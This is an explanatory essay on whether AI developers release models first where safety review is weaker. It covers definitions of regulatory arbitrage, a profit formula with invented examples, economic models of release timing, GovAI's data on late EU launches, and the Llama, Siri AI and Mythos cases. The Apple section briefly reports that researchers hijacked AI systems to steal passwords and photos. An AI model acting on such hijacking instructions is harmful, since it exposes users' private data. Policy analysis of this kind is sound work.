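# Do AI developers release first where safety review is weaker?

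## What counts as sequencing a release to avoid safety review?

Release sequencing means making a product available in different jurisdictions at different times. A company might open an AI product to users in the United States in spring and in the European Union in winter, or leave a country out altogether. Film studios, carmakers and drug companies have done this for decades, mostly for commercial reasons. The order matters for safety because it can determine which authority examines a product first, and which public uses it while its faults are still unknown.

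A developer might choose its release order to avoid safety review. It would launch first in countries where review is weak, let the faults emerge there, and enter stricter countries later with a repaired product or a large following. To outsiders, this can look the same as a release that was delayed in some countries for translation, so the terms need careful definition before any case can count as evidence.

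### Approval, duties and a company's own checks

Safety review, in the broad sense, is any check for harm that a product must pass before or soon after release, whether the law or the developer's own rules require it.

The strictest form of safety review is pre-market approval, in which an authority, or a body it has accredited, must agree before anyone sells or uses the product. Drugs, aircraft and many medical devices need it, including devices that run on AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to extend approval to the most capable AI models, uses American aircraft certification as its template and traces drug approval back to a disaster in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory had approved the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had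 tested it for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 extended that period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety.

Other laws impose duties but let the developer decide whether to release. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a draft American bill that would require developers to publish a report on a new model's risks and intended uses by the day they deploy it. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, from the law firm King & Spalding, Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would go further by giving the government access to the model for testing, but the government could not block the release or order repairs.

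A developer may also hold a product back because it fails the company's own tests. Massengill's laboratory ran this kind of check, which is weak because the company decides what to look for. A developer that launches in another country escapes its home regulator's review, but its own rules still bind it unless it applies them more loosely in some places than in others.

American practice in 2026 fits none of these forms neatly. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in June, invited developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)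 that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its testing framework. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how strict American review is, which makes it hard to call another country's review weaker.

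Most AI rules do not require approval before release, so a developer that launches first in a lightly regulated country often has no approval to avoid, only some duties or a delay at most. China is an exception; the James Madison Institute describes a government veto over the AI products that citizens there may use.

### Regulatory arbitrage and evasive sequencing

Choosing a launch order to avoid safety review is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where or how to act because the rules there are lighter. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, from the United Nations University, compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. Legal scholars have defined the term in several ways, but Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, finds that all their definitions involve designing an activity to obtain a particular legal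 treatment. A company that benefits from a light rule without having planned to is not engaged in regulatory arbitrage under these definitions.

Pollman also distinguishes arbitrage between jurisdictions from arbitrage between legal categories. A company that sells a diagnostic chatbot as a "wellness companion" to keep it outside a country's medical rules would be exploiting a legal category, regardless of the order of release. Even arbitrage between jurisdictions often involves no sequencing. Before a stricter European privacy law took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Those users already had the service, so the change did not affect when anyone received it.

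Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write in *AI regulation* that companies can respond to a burdensome rule by complying with it, withdrawing from the market, or evading it. A company evades a rule, in their sense, by moving an activity to a jurisdiction with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original country. They give the example of Google Books, for which Google scanned books in the United States, where the copyright doctrine of fair use protected it, and readers in Europe could use the result. They consider evasion relatively rare, even among firms that deliver digital goods, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws to conduct abroad.

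Evasive sequencing, by contrast, means releasing first in a place because its review is weaker, when stricter review would have stopped, delayed or changed the release. The developer need not serve customers in the stricter country from abroad, and may stay out of that market for years. "Evasive" does not imply lawbreaking, since such a launch can be entirely legal in the country where it happens. Pollman mentions the word "avoision", which the legal scholar Leo Katz coined for conduct that might be either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion.

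### Four patterns

Arguments about staggered releases tend to run together four patterns. The examples are invented.

- A strict market served late: an American company launches a voice assistant at home in March and in France in November, after finishing the documents that French law demands.
- An early test in a lightly regulated place: the maker of a diagnostic chatbot tries it on patients for six months in a country with no rules on medical software, and only then offers it anywhere else.
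- A move after a refusal: a regulator turns down a driverless-taxi firm because of its braking record, and the firm opens the same service across the border, where it needs no permit.
- Evidence or approval from one place used to enter another: a firm wins approval for a skin-cancer app in a small state that asks for very little, and a larger neighbour accepts that approval in place of its own tests.

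In the voice-assistant case, Americans do bear the early risk, but they would have borne it whatever France required, because the company was always going to launch at home first. French users go eight months without the product, which may be a real loss, but weak review wasn't the reason the company launched in the United States first.

The chatbot trial is harder to judge. Careful developers also begin with small tests, and a country without rules on medical software may have other attractions, such as a shortage of doctors that makes the tool more useful there. Much depends on whether the developer would have run the same trial under stricter supervision. The taxi firm's case is clearer because a regulator has already turned it down, although the firm may have repaired the brakes before it crossed the border. The skin-cancer app puts people outside the small state at risk too. If the larger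 neighbour makes no assessment of its own, people in both countries rely on the small state's light review.

### A test for evasive sequencing

Three questions separate evasive sequencing from its neighbours, and a case needs a yes to each:

1. Would stricter review have stopped, delayed or changed the release?
2. Did the developer choose the place because its review was weaker?
3. Did people there bear a risk that people elsewhere escaped?

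The first question concerns a review that never took place, or took place too late. The best evidence is a refusal letter, or an application that the developer withdrew after a regulator listed the product's defects. Failing that, an investigator can compare the developer's internal test results with the stricter country's standard to see whether the product would have met it. Release dates help because they determine which rules were in force. For instance, the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so a model released elsewhere in 2023 did not avoid a review under them.

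Motive is the hardest part to prove. The best evidence comes from inside the developer, such as a launch plan that ranks countries by how lightly they regulate, a lawyer's memo, emails between the product team and management, or later testimony from staff. Without such evidence, it can help to ask whether the choice makes commercial sense apart from the rules. Pollman retells an example from Victor Fleischer, a scholar of tax law, about a company that would run best if it incorporated in Delaware but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. A first launch in a small market where the developer has no staff and does not speak the language would raise the same suspicion, whereas a first launch at home would not. Developers may have several reasons at once, in which case a useful test is whether the developer would have chosen the same place if safety review there had been as strict as elsewhere.

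A company's public statement that regulation determined its launch order may be true, but it is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, because companies use the threat of leaving to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of that argument, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development towards jurisdictions with minimal oversight. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, many European policymakers believe that American companies deliberately slow their European launches to protest the new rules.

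The evidence for the third question is records of injuries, complaints, recalls and court cases, together with the number of users and the changes the developer made before launching elsewhere. The answer can be yes even if nobody was injured, just as passengers in a taxi with doubtful brakes run a risk even if it doesn't crash. A lack of recorded incidents proves little in a country that reviews products lightly, because it may also keep few records of the harm they do. A yes also doesn't settle whether the early public lost out overall. Patients who receive a good drug two years before their neighbours have taken a risk and may be glad of it.

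### Ordinary reasons for staggering a release

Developers also stagger releases for reasons unrelated to safety review. A chatbot that works well in English may work poorly in Hungarian. A company short of computing capacity may release a model in one region at a time. Revenue from a small country may not cover the cost of a launch. In a poorer country, customers may be unable to pay the usual price, and a discount there can undercut the price elsewhere. Paying customers also expect support in their own language and during their daytime. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research centre GovAI, found 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all. It attributes nine mainly to causes other than regulation, including limited computing capacity, language support and products that were not ready.

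Regulation can delay a launch for reasons other than safety. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU for the time being. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that the company blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and claimed that regulators had rejected every proposal it made. Euronews (2026) lists that law, the AI Act and data protection as the rules that companies most often cite for late European launches. Data protection is a borderline case because it guards people against a real harm, so a check under it can count as safety review in the broad sense. But GovAI, which considers data protection the main regulatory barrier, found that the difficulty lay especially in training models on personal data, which is a different concern from whether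 the finished product endangers its users.

All of these causes can produce an earlier release date in one country and a later one in another, so the dates alone cannot show motive. GovAI collected 375 releases by four companies and still had to search public sources for the likely reason behind each delay; it calls its attributions tentative. Those attributions explain why releases came late to the EU or the UK, but not why the developer began where it did, and whether the sequencing was evasive depends on that choice. Even the dates can be ambiguous. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but software developers in Europe could build on the same model from the first day.

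Release dates are stronger evidence of avoidance when they change with the rules. If a company had always launched first in one country, then switched to another in the month the first tightened its review, the switch would be worth investigating. Ruling out other reasons, such as a new data centre or a cheaper sales team, would still require the company's internal documents or an account from someone who was present when the decision was made.

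## When would a developer gain by launching first under weaker review?

Suppose a developer has finished a product and wants to sell it in two markets. One requires a safety review that takes several months, and the other requires almost nothing. The developer can wait for the review and then launch everywhere, or it can launch now in the lightly regulated market and enter the strict one when the review ends. Sales in the strict market start on the same day under both plans, so they drop out of the comparison. The gain from launching early is then:

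T·m + v − p·D − F

T is the length of the review in months and m is the monthly profit in the early market, so the developer would give up T·m in profit by waiting. The variable v is the value of what it learns from early users, which might include faults it can repair before the strict launch. The chance of a serious incident that waiting would have prevented is p, and D is the developer's loss from such an incident through compensation, lost customers and perhaps a harsher review in the strict market. F is the cost of running a separate release.

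### An invented example

Suppose the review takes three months and the early market earns $4 million a month. The developer values the lessons at $5 million and would spend $3 million on the separate release. It puts the chance of an incident at 5% and its own loss from one at $200 million. Launching early then gains it $4 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the result changes with the assumptions.

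| Case | T·m | v | p·D | F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 12 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of an incident is 10% | 12 | 5 | 20 | 3 | −6 |
| Early market earns $1 million a month | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 | −5 |
| Developer can lose at most $100 million | 12 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Review takes 12 months; chance of an incident is 19% | 48 | 5 | 38 | 3 | 12 |

The developer breaks even when p is 7%, because 7% of $200 million equals the $14 million it would otherwise gain. The decision can therefore depend on a few percentage points in a probability that nobody can estimate well before launch.

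In the last row, an incident is as likely in each quarter as in the basic example, so the chance of at least one over a year is about 19%. Launching early is still more profitable than in the basic example, because waiting would lose the developer a whole year's profit. So if a product has defects serious enough that the strict regulator would demand a year of repairs, its developer has more to gain from launching elsewhere first than a competitor whose product would pass at once, unless the defects also make an incident much more likely.

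If the stricter review doesn't delay a launch, launching first under weaker review gives the developer no extra time to earn money or learn from users. This can happen because the review is quick, because it runs while the developer is still translating the product and hiring support staff, or because the law allows sales to begin before the review ends. The developer might still sell a version with fewer safeguards in the lightly regulated market, but it would gain nothing by selling it there first.

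A company may gain a great deal from launching early at home simply because its home market is large, so a gain alone is not evidence that it chose its launch order to avoid stricter review.

### Harm that the developer does not pay for

The formula includes an injury only to the extent that the developer bears its cost. Suppose an incident in the basic example would also cost users and bystanders $300 million that no court would make the developer pay. At a 5% chance, their expected harm is $15 million, so the developer still gains $4 million but there is an overall loss of $11 million. Early access may also benefit users, and if three months of it is worth over $11 million more to them than they pay, the early launch is beneficial overall, although the people who benefit may not be the people who get hurt.

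Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse this gap in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a model with one developer and many households. Without regulation, the developer considers only the part of the harm that it suffers itself, which in the model is at most what a single household suffers. A planner acting for society would count the harm to every household. In a country of ten million households, the developer would therefore consider at most about a ten-millionth of the total.

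They also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. A developer that puts p at 5% when the true figure is 10% would launch early expecting to gain $4 million, when it should expect to lose $6 million. Making the developer pay for harm afterwards does not fully correct this, because an optimist doesn't expect to pay. Limited liability weakens the deterrent further, since a company can't pay more than it has.

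The benefit a developer creates but does not capture can also be larger than the harm it causes but does not bear. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models AI releases as a race between firms and finds that a planner would release more often than the competing firms do at every release cost examined, because the firms capture only part of the value they create. Whether a developer launches too early or too late for the public good therefore depends on how the uncaptured benefit compares with the harm it does not bear.

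### How governments and companies respond to each other

The calculation so far treats the rules as fixed, but governments can change them in response to what companies do. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. It may choose not to because the harm seems small, because enforcement would be expensive, or because companies have captured it, bending its policy to their own interests. If it does regulate, companies either comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies may then leave the market.

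Within one country, the game can end in four ways. If the government does not regulate, companies operate freely and citizens may bear the risk. If it does regulate, companies may comply and adapt their products, which is more likely when evading the rules costs more than following them or when companies fear tougher rules later. Often some companies comply while others evade, because the government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close the loopholes. If companies withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China over its censorship laws, the country keeps its rules but may lose access to the technology.

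A developer that expects the government to step up enforcement will take this into account before it launches. For example, if the strict country would hold an incident abroad against the developer, D is larger and the developer gains less from launching early. However, the game doesn't include the choice of launch date. A developer that launches abroad and later passes the strict country's review counts as compliant, even if it chose that order to delay the review by a year.

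Governments also compete to attract AI companies and investment, and companies can exploit this competition. A country could attract launches by shortening its review, buying the product for public services (which raises m), or shielding developers from lawsuits (which lowers D). Lancieri and colleagues believe that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing European privacy law. They also interpret President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several Biden administration safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to move operations to the United States.

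But a developer can keep its offices and laboratories in one country and release a model first in another, and the release by itself brings that second country few jobs. Competition for investment may therefore weaken safety rules without changing which countries get a product first.

Rivalry between countries also does not always make them less cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to reduce its dangers. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off deploying unless it catches up with the leader.

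Lancieri and colleagues describe four outcomes for the world as a whole, each of which would affect the gain from an early launch differently:

- Many local regimes: countries keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage. Developers can still gain from an early launch wherever one country's review takes longer than another's.
- International harmonisation: countries align their rules through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rule-making. If review then takes equally long everywhere, no market offers a head start. This would be true even if the common standard were low.
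- Unilateral imposition, often called the Brussels effect: companies adopt the strictest large market's standard worldwide, as Apple did with USB-C chargers after the EU required them. The product is then the same everywhere, but a company might still sell it elsewhere before the strict market has finished reviewing it.
- Global fragmentation: each country insists on its own regime, and companies must build separate products or abandon some markets. Separate releases become more expensive, and lessons from one product are less useful for the next.

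Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to the last outcome, moderated by cooperation among allies. They consider global harmonisation or a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the near future. They illustrate the game with examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. These examples make the moves plausible but do not show how often AI developers choose each one.

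### Mandatory tests

In several recent models, a government requires a test before release. In the 2026 model by Guerreiro and colleagues, nobody knows at first how harmful an AI product will be. The developer can release it to everyone immediately or to a limited group in a beta test. Testing on a larger group gives a better chance of learning something about the harm but exposes more people to it. Without regulation, the developer tests on too many people, or skips the test when it should run one, because it bears little of the harm.

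Under the best policy in this model, when uncertainty is large, the regulator limits the first release to a group of the right size, then uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. This works even if the regulator can't tell what the developer believes about the risks, whereas a tax would have to be adjusted to those beliefs. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval fell short of the best outcome, and that tests combined with liability came close to it.

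The two-stage policy works only if the product can be withdrawn. If a release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, testing it on the public comes too late to help. The regulator should then allow only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) considers two firms racing to release. Each firm's model improves with development time, but the firm that releases first captures more than half the market. Both would earn more if both waited, but each releases early because the other could release first. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm takes 70% of the market and the firms release after 0.38 units of development time, while the best time for society would be 2.64 units. A minimum quality standard set at the level a model reaches at 2.64 units removes the problem because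 neither firm can release before then.

Qi assumes that a better model is always a safer one. That assumption fits a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes with further training, but longer development could increase the harm from a model if the danger comes from its growing skill at cyberattacks.

### Mandatory waiting periods

A government could also require developers to wait for a fixed period between declaring a model finished and releasing it. Qi argues that this backfires if developers must leave the model unchanged during the wait, just as a drug company must not reformulate a drug during regulatory review. According to Qi, firms would declare their models finished earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so release worse models on the same date as before.

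The mathematics in the paper does not support this conclusion. A firm chooses when to declare by comparing its profits from going first and going second. A waiting period delays both profits equally and so reduces both by the same proportion, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The firms would declare when they would have released anyway, and the public would receive the same models later. Whether the delay is good or bad depends on the models. In Qi's example, the rushed release does more harm than good, so postponing it would slightly reduce the loss. Qi also accepts that a waiting period can help if developers may keep improving the model in the meantime.

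Another objection to mandatory delay is that it could make it harder for rival firms to restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model when two competing firms would slow down without government intervention. Both firms face a possible disaster once the more advanced of them gets too far ahead of safety research. If the risk is high enough, they can restrain each other, because each sees when the other speeds up and can respond. A lag between building a capability and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A mandatory waiting period could lengthen that lag, although a duty to disclose internal progress would counteract the effect.

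### Do these results hold for several jurisdictions?

Most of this work considers a single regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues state that their analysis covers one country. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models as players in a regulation game. It notes that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules but leaves competition between regulators to future research.

Qi acknowledges that a quality standard binds firms only where it applies, and that they may release earlier elsewhere. If only one of two countries adopts the ideal standard, firms keep racing in the other, and the public there receives the rushed product. That race might even speed up. In Qi's model, firms release earlier when being first is worth more, and a lead in the unregulated country would be worth more if it also helped win customers in the regulated one later. The standard would still protect people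 in the country that adopted it.

Adding a second country changes the result on beta tests more. In the one-country model, the regulator weighs the harm to the test group against the value of the information for everyone. A regulator that cares only about its own public would prefer the test to happen abroad, where foreigners bear the risk and the results are just as useful. The developer may agree if foreign users are cheaper to recruit or less likely to sue. A test requirement could therefore create a reason to launch first under weaker review, unless the regulator also sets conditions on where and how the test is run.

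Companies face a similar temptation to let others go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that some firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. In the formula, a firm that holds back gets part of v without launching.

Early release to chosen users can also make a launch safer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies models that help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. If the developer gives the model to defenders first, they can repair weaknesses before attackers gain the same capability. The best length for this head start depends on how much the developer loses by delaying the wider release. An early public launch in one country would end the head start if attackers could use the model there, because they can attack computers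 anywhere.

For some dangers, the order of release may not matter. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the risk of disaster comes from developing a technology, not from using it. If that is right, a model that never leaves the laboratory is as dangerous as a released one, and a country gains no protection from that danger by receiving the model late.

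## Which markets receive new AI models late, and why?

American AI companies usually release a new model in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom at the same time. When one of these markets gets a model late, it is most often the EU. GovAI collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU received 11% of them later than the United States or not at all, and the UK 7%.

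Those shares amount to roughly 41 releases for the EU and 26 for the UK. The total of about 67 is close to the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined, so GovAI probably counted a model that came late to both markets as two cases.

### Which releases came late

Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and about 15% in the UK. The EU average for all four was 11%, so the combined rate for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic must have been well below Meta's.

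Europeans seldom had to wait for the most capable model of the day. GovAI checked this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by their combined results on many tests. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited only once, during the 71-day delay to the web version of Claude 3 Opus in spring 2024. Developers in the EU already had the model, so a European might have used it in another company's app in the first week. The late web launch therefore delayed only part of the public's exposure to it.

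Some consumer products have taken much longer, and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (April 2025) lists several.

| Product | Arrival in the EU, compared with the US |
|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results | 9 months later, in eight member states |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months later |
| Llama 4 | Not released |

The delays GovAI counted became less common over time, and it found none among the models the four companies released publicly in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this is because the companies had turned from research groups into commercial organisations, with experienced compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators had also explained more clearly how data protection law applies to language models.

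Five months is a short period, though. The dataset averages about four releases a month, or about 20 in five months. If each of those 20 had an independent 11% chance of delay, there would be about a 10% chance that all of them arrived on time. Luck is a less likely explanation if the companies were releasing models faster than that by 2026.

Journalists covering consumer technology got a different impression. Markeviciute (2026), writing for EU Tech Loop and Euronews in June, described a growing number of companies that delay features in the EU or withhold them entirely. Both accounts can be right, because a company may offer a model to developers everywhere but keep a phone assistant built on it out of Europe. GovAI's dataset also contains no releases by Apple, the company behind the best-known delay of 2026.

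### Why data protection matters so much

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine have other causes, and three fall in neither group. The main barrier is data protection law, which in the EU means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and text collected from the internet contains a lot of it. For several years companies had to guess which legal basis European regulators would accept for training, and a company that guessed wrongly could face an investigation after launch. Because the GDPR does not require a regulator's approval before a language model is released, companies had no fixed review period to plan around. Waiting for regulators to settle the question could take a month or a year.

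Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models, probably because a face or voice can identify a person even when the data doesn't include their name.

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays, which suggests that delays depend partly on how the law is applied. GovAI thinks the difference is likely because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to training and deploying language models. If so, the EU could shorten some delays by giving clearer guidance, without lowering its standard of protection. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, says in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute) that policymakers should treat delayed access as one of the drawbacks when they design and apply AI rules.

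GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act, which politicians and companies often blame for delays, delayed any release in this period. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the dataset, and the authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, after the dataset ends. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

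Companies had begun to cite the AI Act well before its duties on general-purpose models took effect. In November 2024, nine months before those duties began, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) matched recent European delays to the laws cited for them: the GDPR for Meta, the Digital Markets Act for Apple and the AI Act for OpenAI. OpenAI may have been preparing early, or it may have been concerned about other parts of the Act. Its Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT, later went on sale in Europe, according to CEPA.

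### How far to trust the stated causes

GovAI calls regulation the primary cause of the 56 cases but doesn't claim it was the only one. Its public sources for a late launch are often the company's own announcement and news stories based on it. A company whose product isn't ready has an obvious reason to blame a regulator, but a company delayed by regulation has little reason to claim its product is unfinished. Any mistakes in classifying the causes would therefore tend to exaggerate the role of regulation.

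GovAI would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 cases before regulation accounted for just half of the total, so a few errors would not overturn the main finding.

The study was not designed to detect whether companies order their releases to avoid safety review, and it is less useful for that purpose. It measures delays from the American launch, so it would miss an earlier trial in another country, such as Microsoft's chatbot test in India in 2022. It would also miss a riskier version of a model released elsewhere under the same name and on the same day as a safer one, because it would count both as on time. All four companies in the study are American, so it doesn't show the order in which Chinese or European developers enter foreign markets.

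The figures show that the EU, a strict market, often receives new models late. Nothing in this pattern indicates that the companies chose the United States first because its safety review was weaker. Two of the delays show in more detail what the companies were trying to avoid.

### Meta's Llama models

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers a model learns in training) so that other people can run and adapt them. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. The difficulty was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Meta wanted to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, but it had paused that plan a month earlier at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It still intended to release the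 models in the UK, even though the UK has a similar law.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, grants individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there no rights to the multimodal models. They could still use the text-only models. All the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 were multimodal, so the exclusion covered the whole family.

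The terms make an exception for end users of products that contain one of these models. So an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and offer it to people in France, but a French company has no licence to build the same app, and a French researcher has no licence to run the model to test it for dangerous behaviour. These terms make more sense as a way to limit Meta's legal exposure than as a safety measure, since they let the model reach the European public but exclude many of the Europeans best placed to check it.

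Meta's plan to serve the UK and skip the EU is hard to call evasive sequencing, though it resembles a choice of the place with weaker review. British enforcement was lighter, and Meta said openly that European regulation was the obstacle. But the third condition for evasive sequencing is that people in the early market bear a risk that others escape. British users who downloaded Llama were not testing it on behalf of the EU, and any harm from training on personal posts falls mainly on the people who wrote them. Most of that harm has already happened by the time Meta decides where to release the model.

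According to TechRepublic, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb insist that developers must make products that respect their customers' safety and privacy, and they reject the complaint that late launches simply leave Europeans worse off. On this view, the company causes the delay by building a product that does not comply with the law. CEPA's account of the 2024 disputes gives this view some support, because Google agreed to more transparency and stronger user protections for its AI models in Europe.

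A delayed launch may leave users without new safeguards as well as new features. Taylor Wessing quotes Meta's vice president for content policy as saying in 2024 that European regulation can "slow down the launch of safety and integrity tools", though this is a company's claim about its own product.

### Apple's AI features

Apple has twice kept its main AI features off European iPhones, and both times it blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The law requires a "gatekeeper", a company whose platform the European Commission has designated, to let other companies' products use the same operating system functions that its own products use.

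The first delay affected Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant features. Apple released it on iPhones in the US in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later. CEPA noted that English-speaking Mac users in the EU could use it while iPhone owners there were still waiting.

The second is the delay to Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant. The delay began on 8 June 2026. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) gave no date for Siri AI's arrival on EU iPhones and iPads. Apple Watches would lack it too because they depend on a paired iPhone. Developers in the EU could not test its new features for their iPhone apps.

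Apple says it made its decision for safety reasons. It argues that the regulators' reading of the DMA would let any company's assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act inside other apps without the user continually watching. Apple points out that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It says it designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, that would let rival assistants use the same functions safely. Apple says it offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the intermediary over 18 months, but that the Commission refused.

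The Commission disputes nearly all of this. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple" from introducing new products. He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which other assistants could not have competed equally with Siri for iPhone users. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that Apple made no concrete proposal for access that would comply with the law, and that a long exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

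Apple and the Commission may be describing the same offer. Apple would call a plan to launch Siri AI at once and open the system to rivals over the following 18 months a gradual introduction, while the Commission would call it a period of non-compliance. Their disagreement about danger is harder to settle from outside. The DMA allows a gatekeeper to take security measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified, but Apple could not decide by itself how long rivals should wait. If it had launched without complying, it would have risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

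The delay of Siri AI in the EU closely follows the scope of a competition rule, the DMA. Apple planned to offer the assistant there on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. A safety review of the assistant would have applied to the Mac as well, since a Mac also holds passwords, messages and photographs.

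This case also differs from evasive sequencing because the risk Apple describes would arise only if the company launched in the EU and had to give rival assistants deep access to the phone. Americans who use Siri AI therefore do not bear that risk for Europeans. They do encounter the ordinary faults of a new assistant first, but they would have anyway as customers in Apple's home market.

Some observers doubt that the law was the real reason. In mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), the German technology journalist Oliver Schwuchow calls the law a pretext. He argues that Siri AI was probably unfinished, that the test version still lacked many languages, and that Apple could have launched without certain extras, as he says Google does with its assistant Gemini. Google faces the same law, and in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival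 AI services equal access to Android phones.

Apple may also have delayed its assistant on European iPhones to get a rule changed. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) reported in October that the assistant was already answering in French on Macs sold in Europe but was still locked on iPhones. It cited a Bloomberg report that iPhone users would wait until 2027 and that Apple was deliberately using the assistant's absence to put pressure on Brussels. The Commission seems to have expected such tactics. In its Q&A, it accepts that regulated companies may retaliate but argues that the benefits of the DMA outweigh the risk.

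Relations improved over the summer and autumn. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). By early November Apple too was describing the cooperation as constructive, but EU iPhones still had no Siri AI. Schwuchow guessed that the finished version would arrive in the EU and elsewhere in spring 2027. If so, Europeans would have missed mainly the test version and new hardware such as Apple's HomeView, which he expected to go on sale outside the EU in November.

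### When the home government sets the order

In 2026 a few of the most capable models reached Europe late because their developers first offered them through trusted access, which limits a model to selected and vetted users. This had little to do with European law. GovAI's examples are Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind.

Mythos is unusually good at attacking and defending computer systems, and its release went through several stages:

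- Spring 2026: Anthropic gives the first Mythos model to a limited group of organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases two new models, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted partners only.
- Later in June: the US Commerce Department applies export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models.
- September: the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtains access to Mythos 5.

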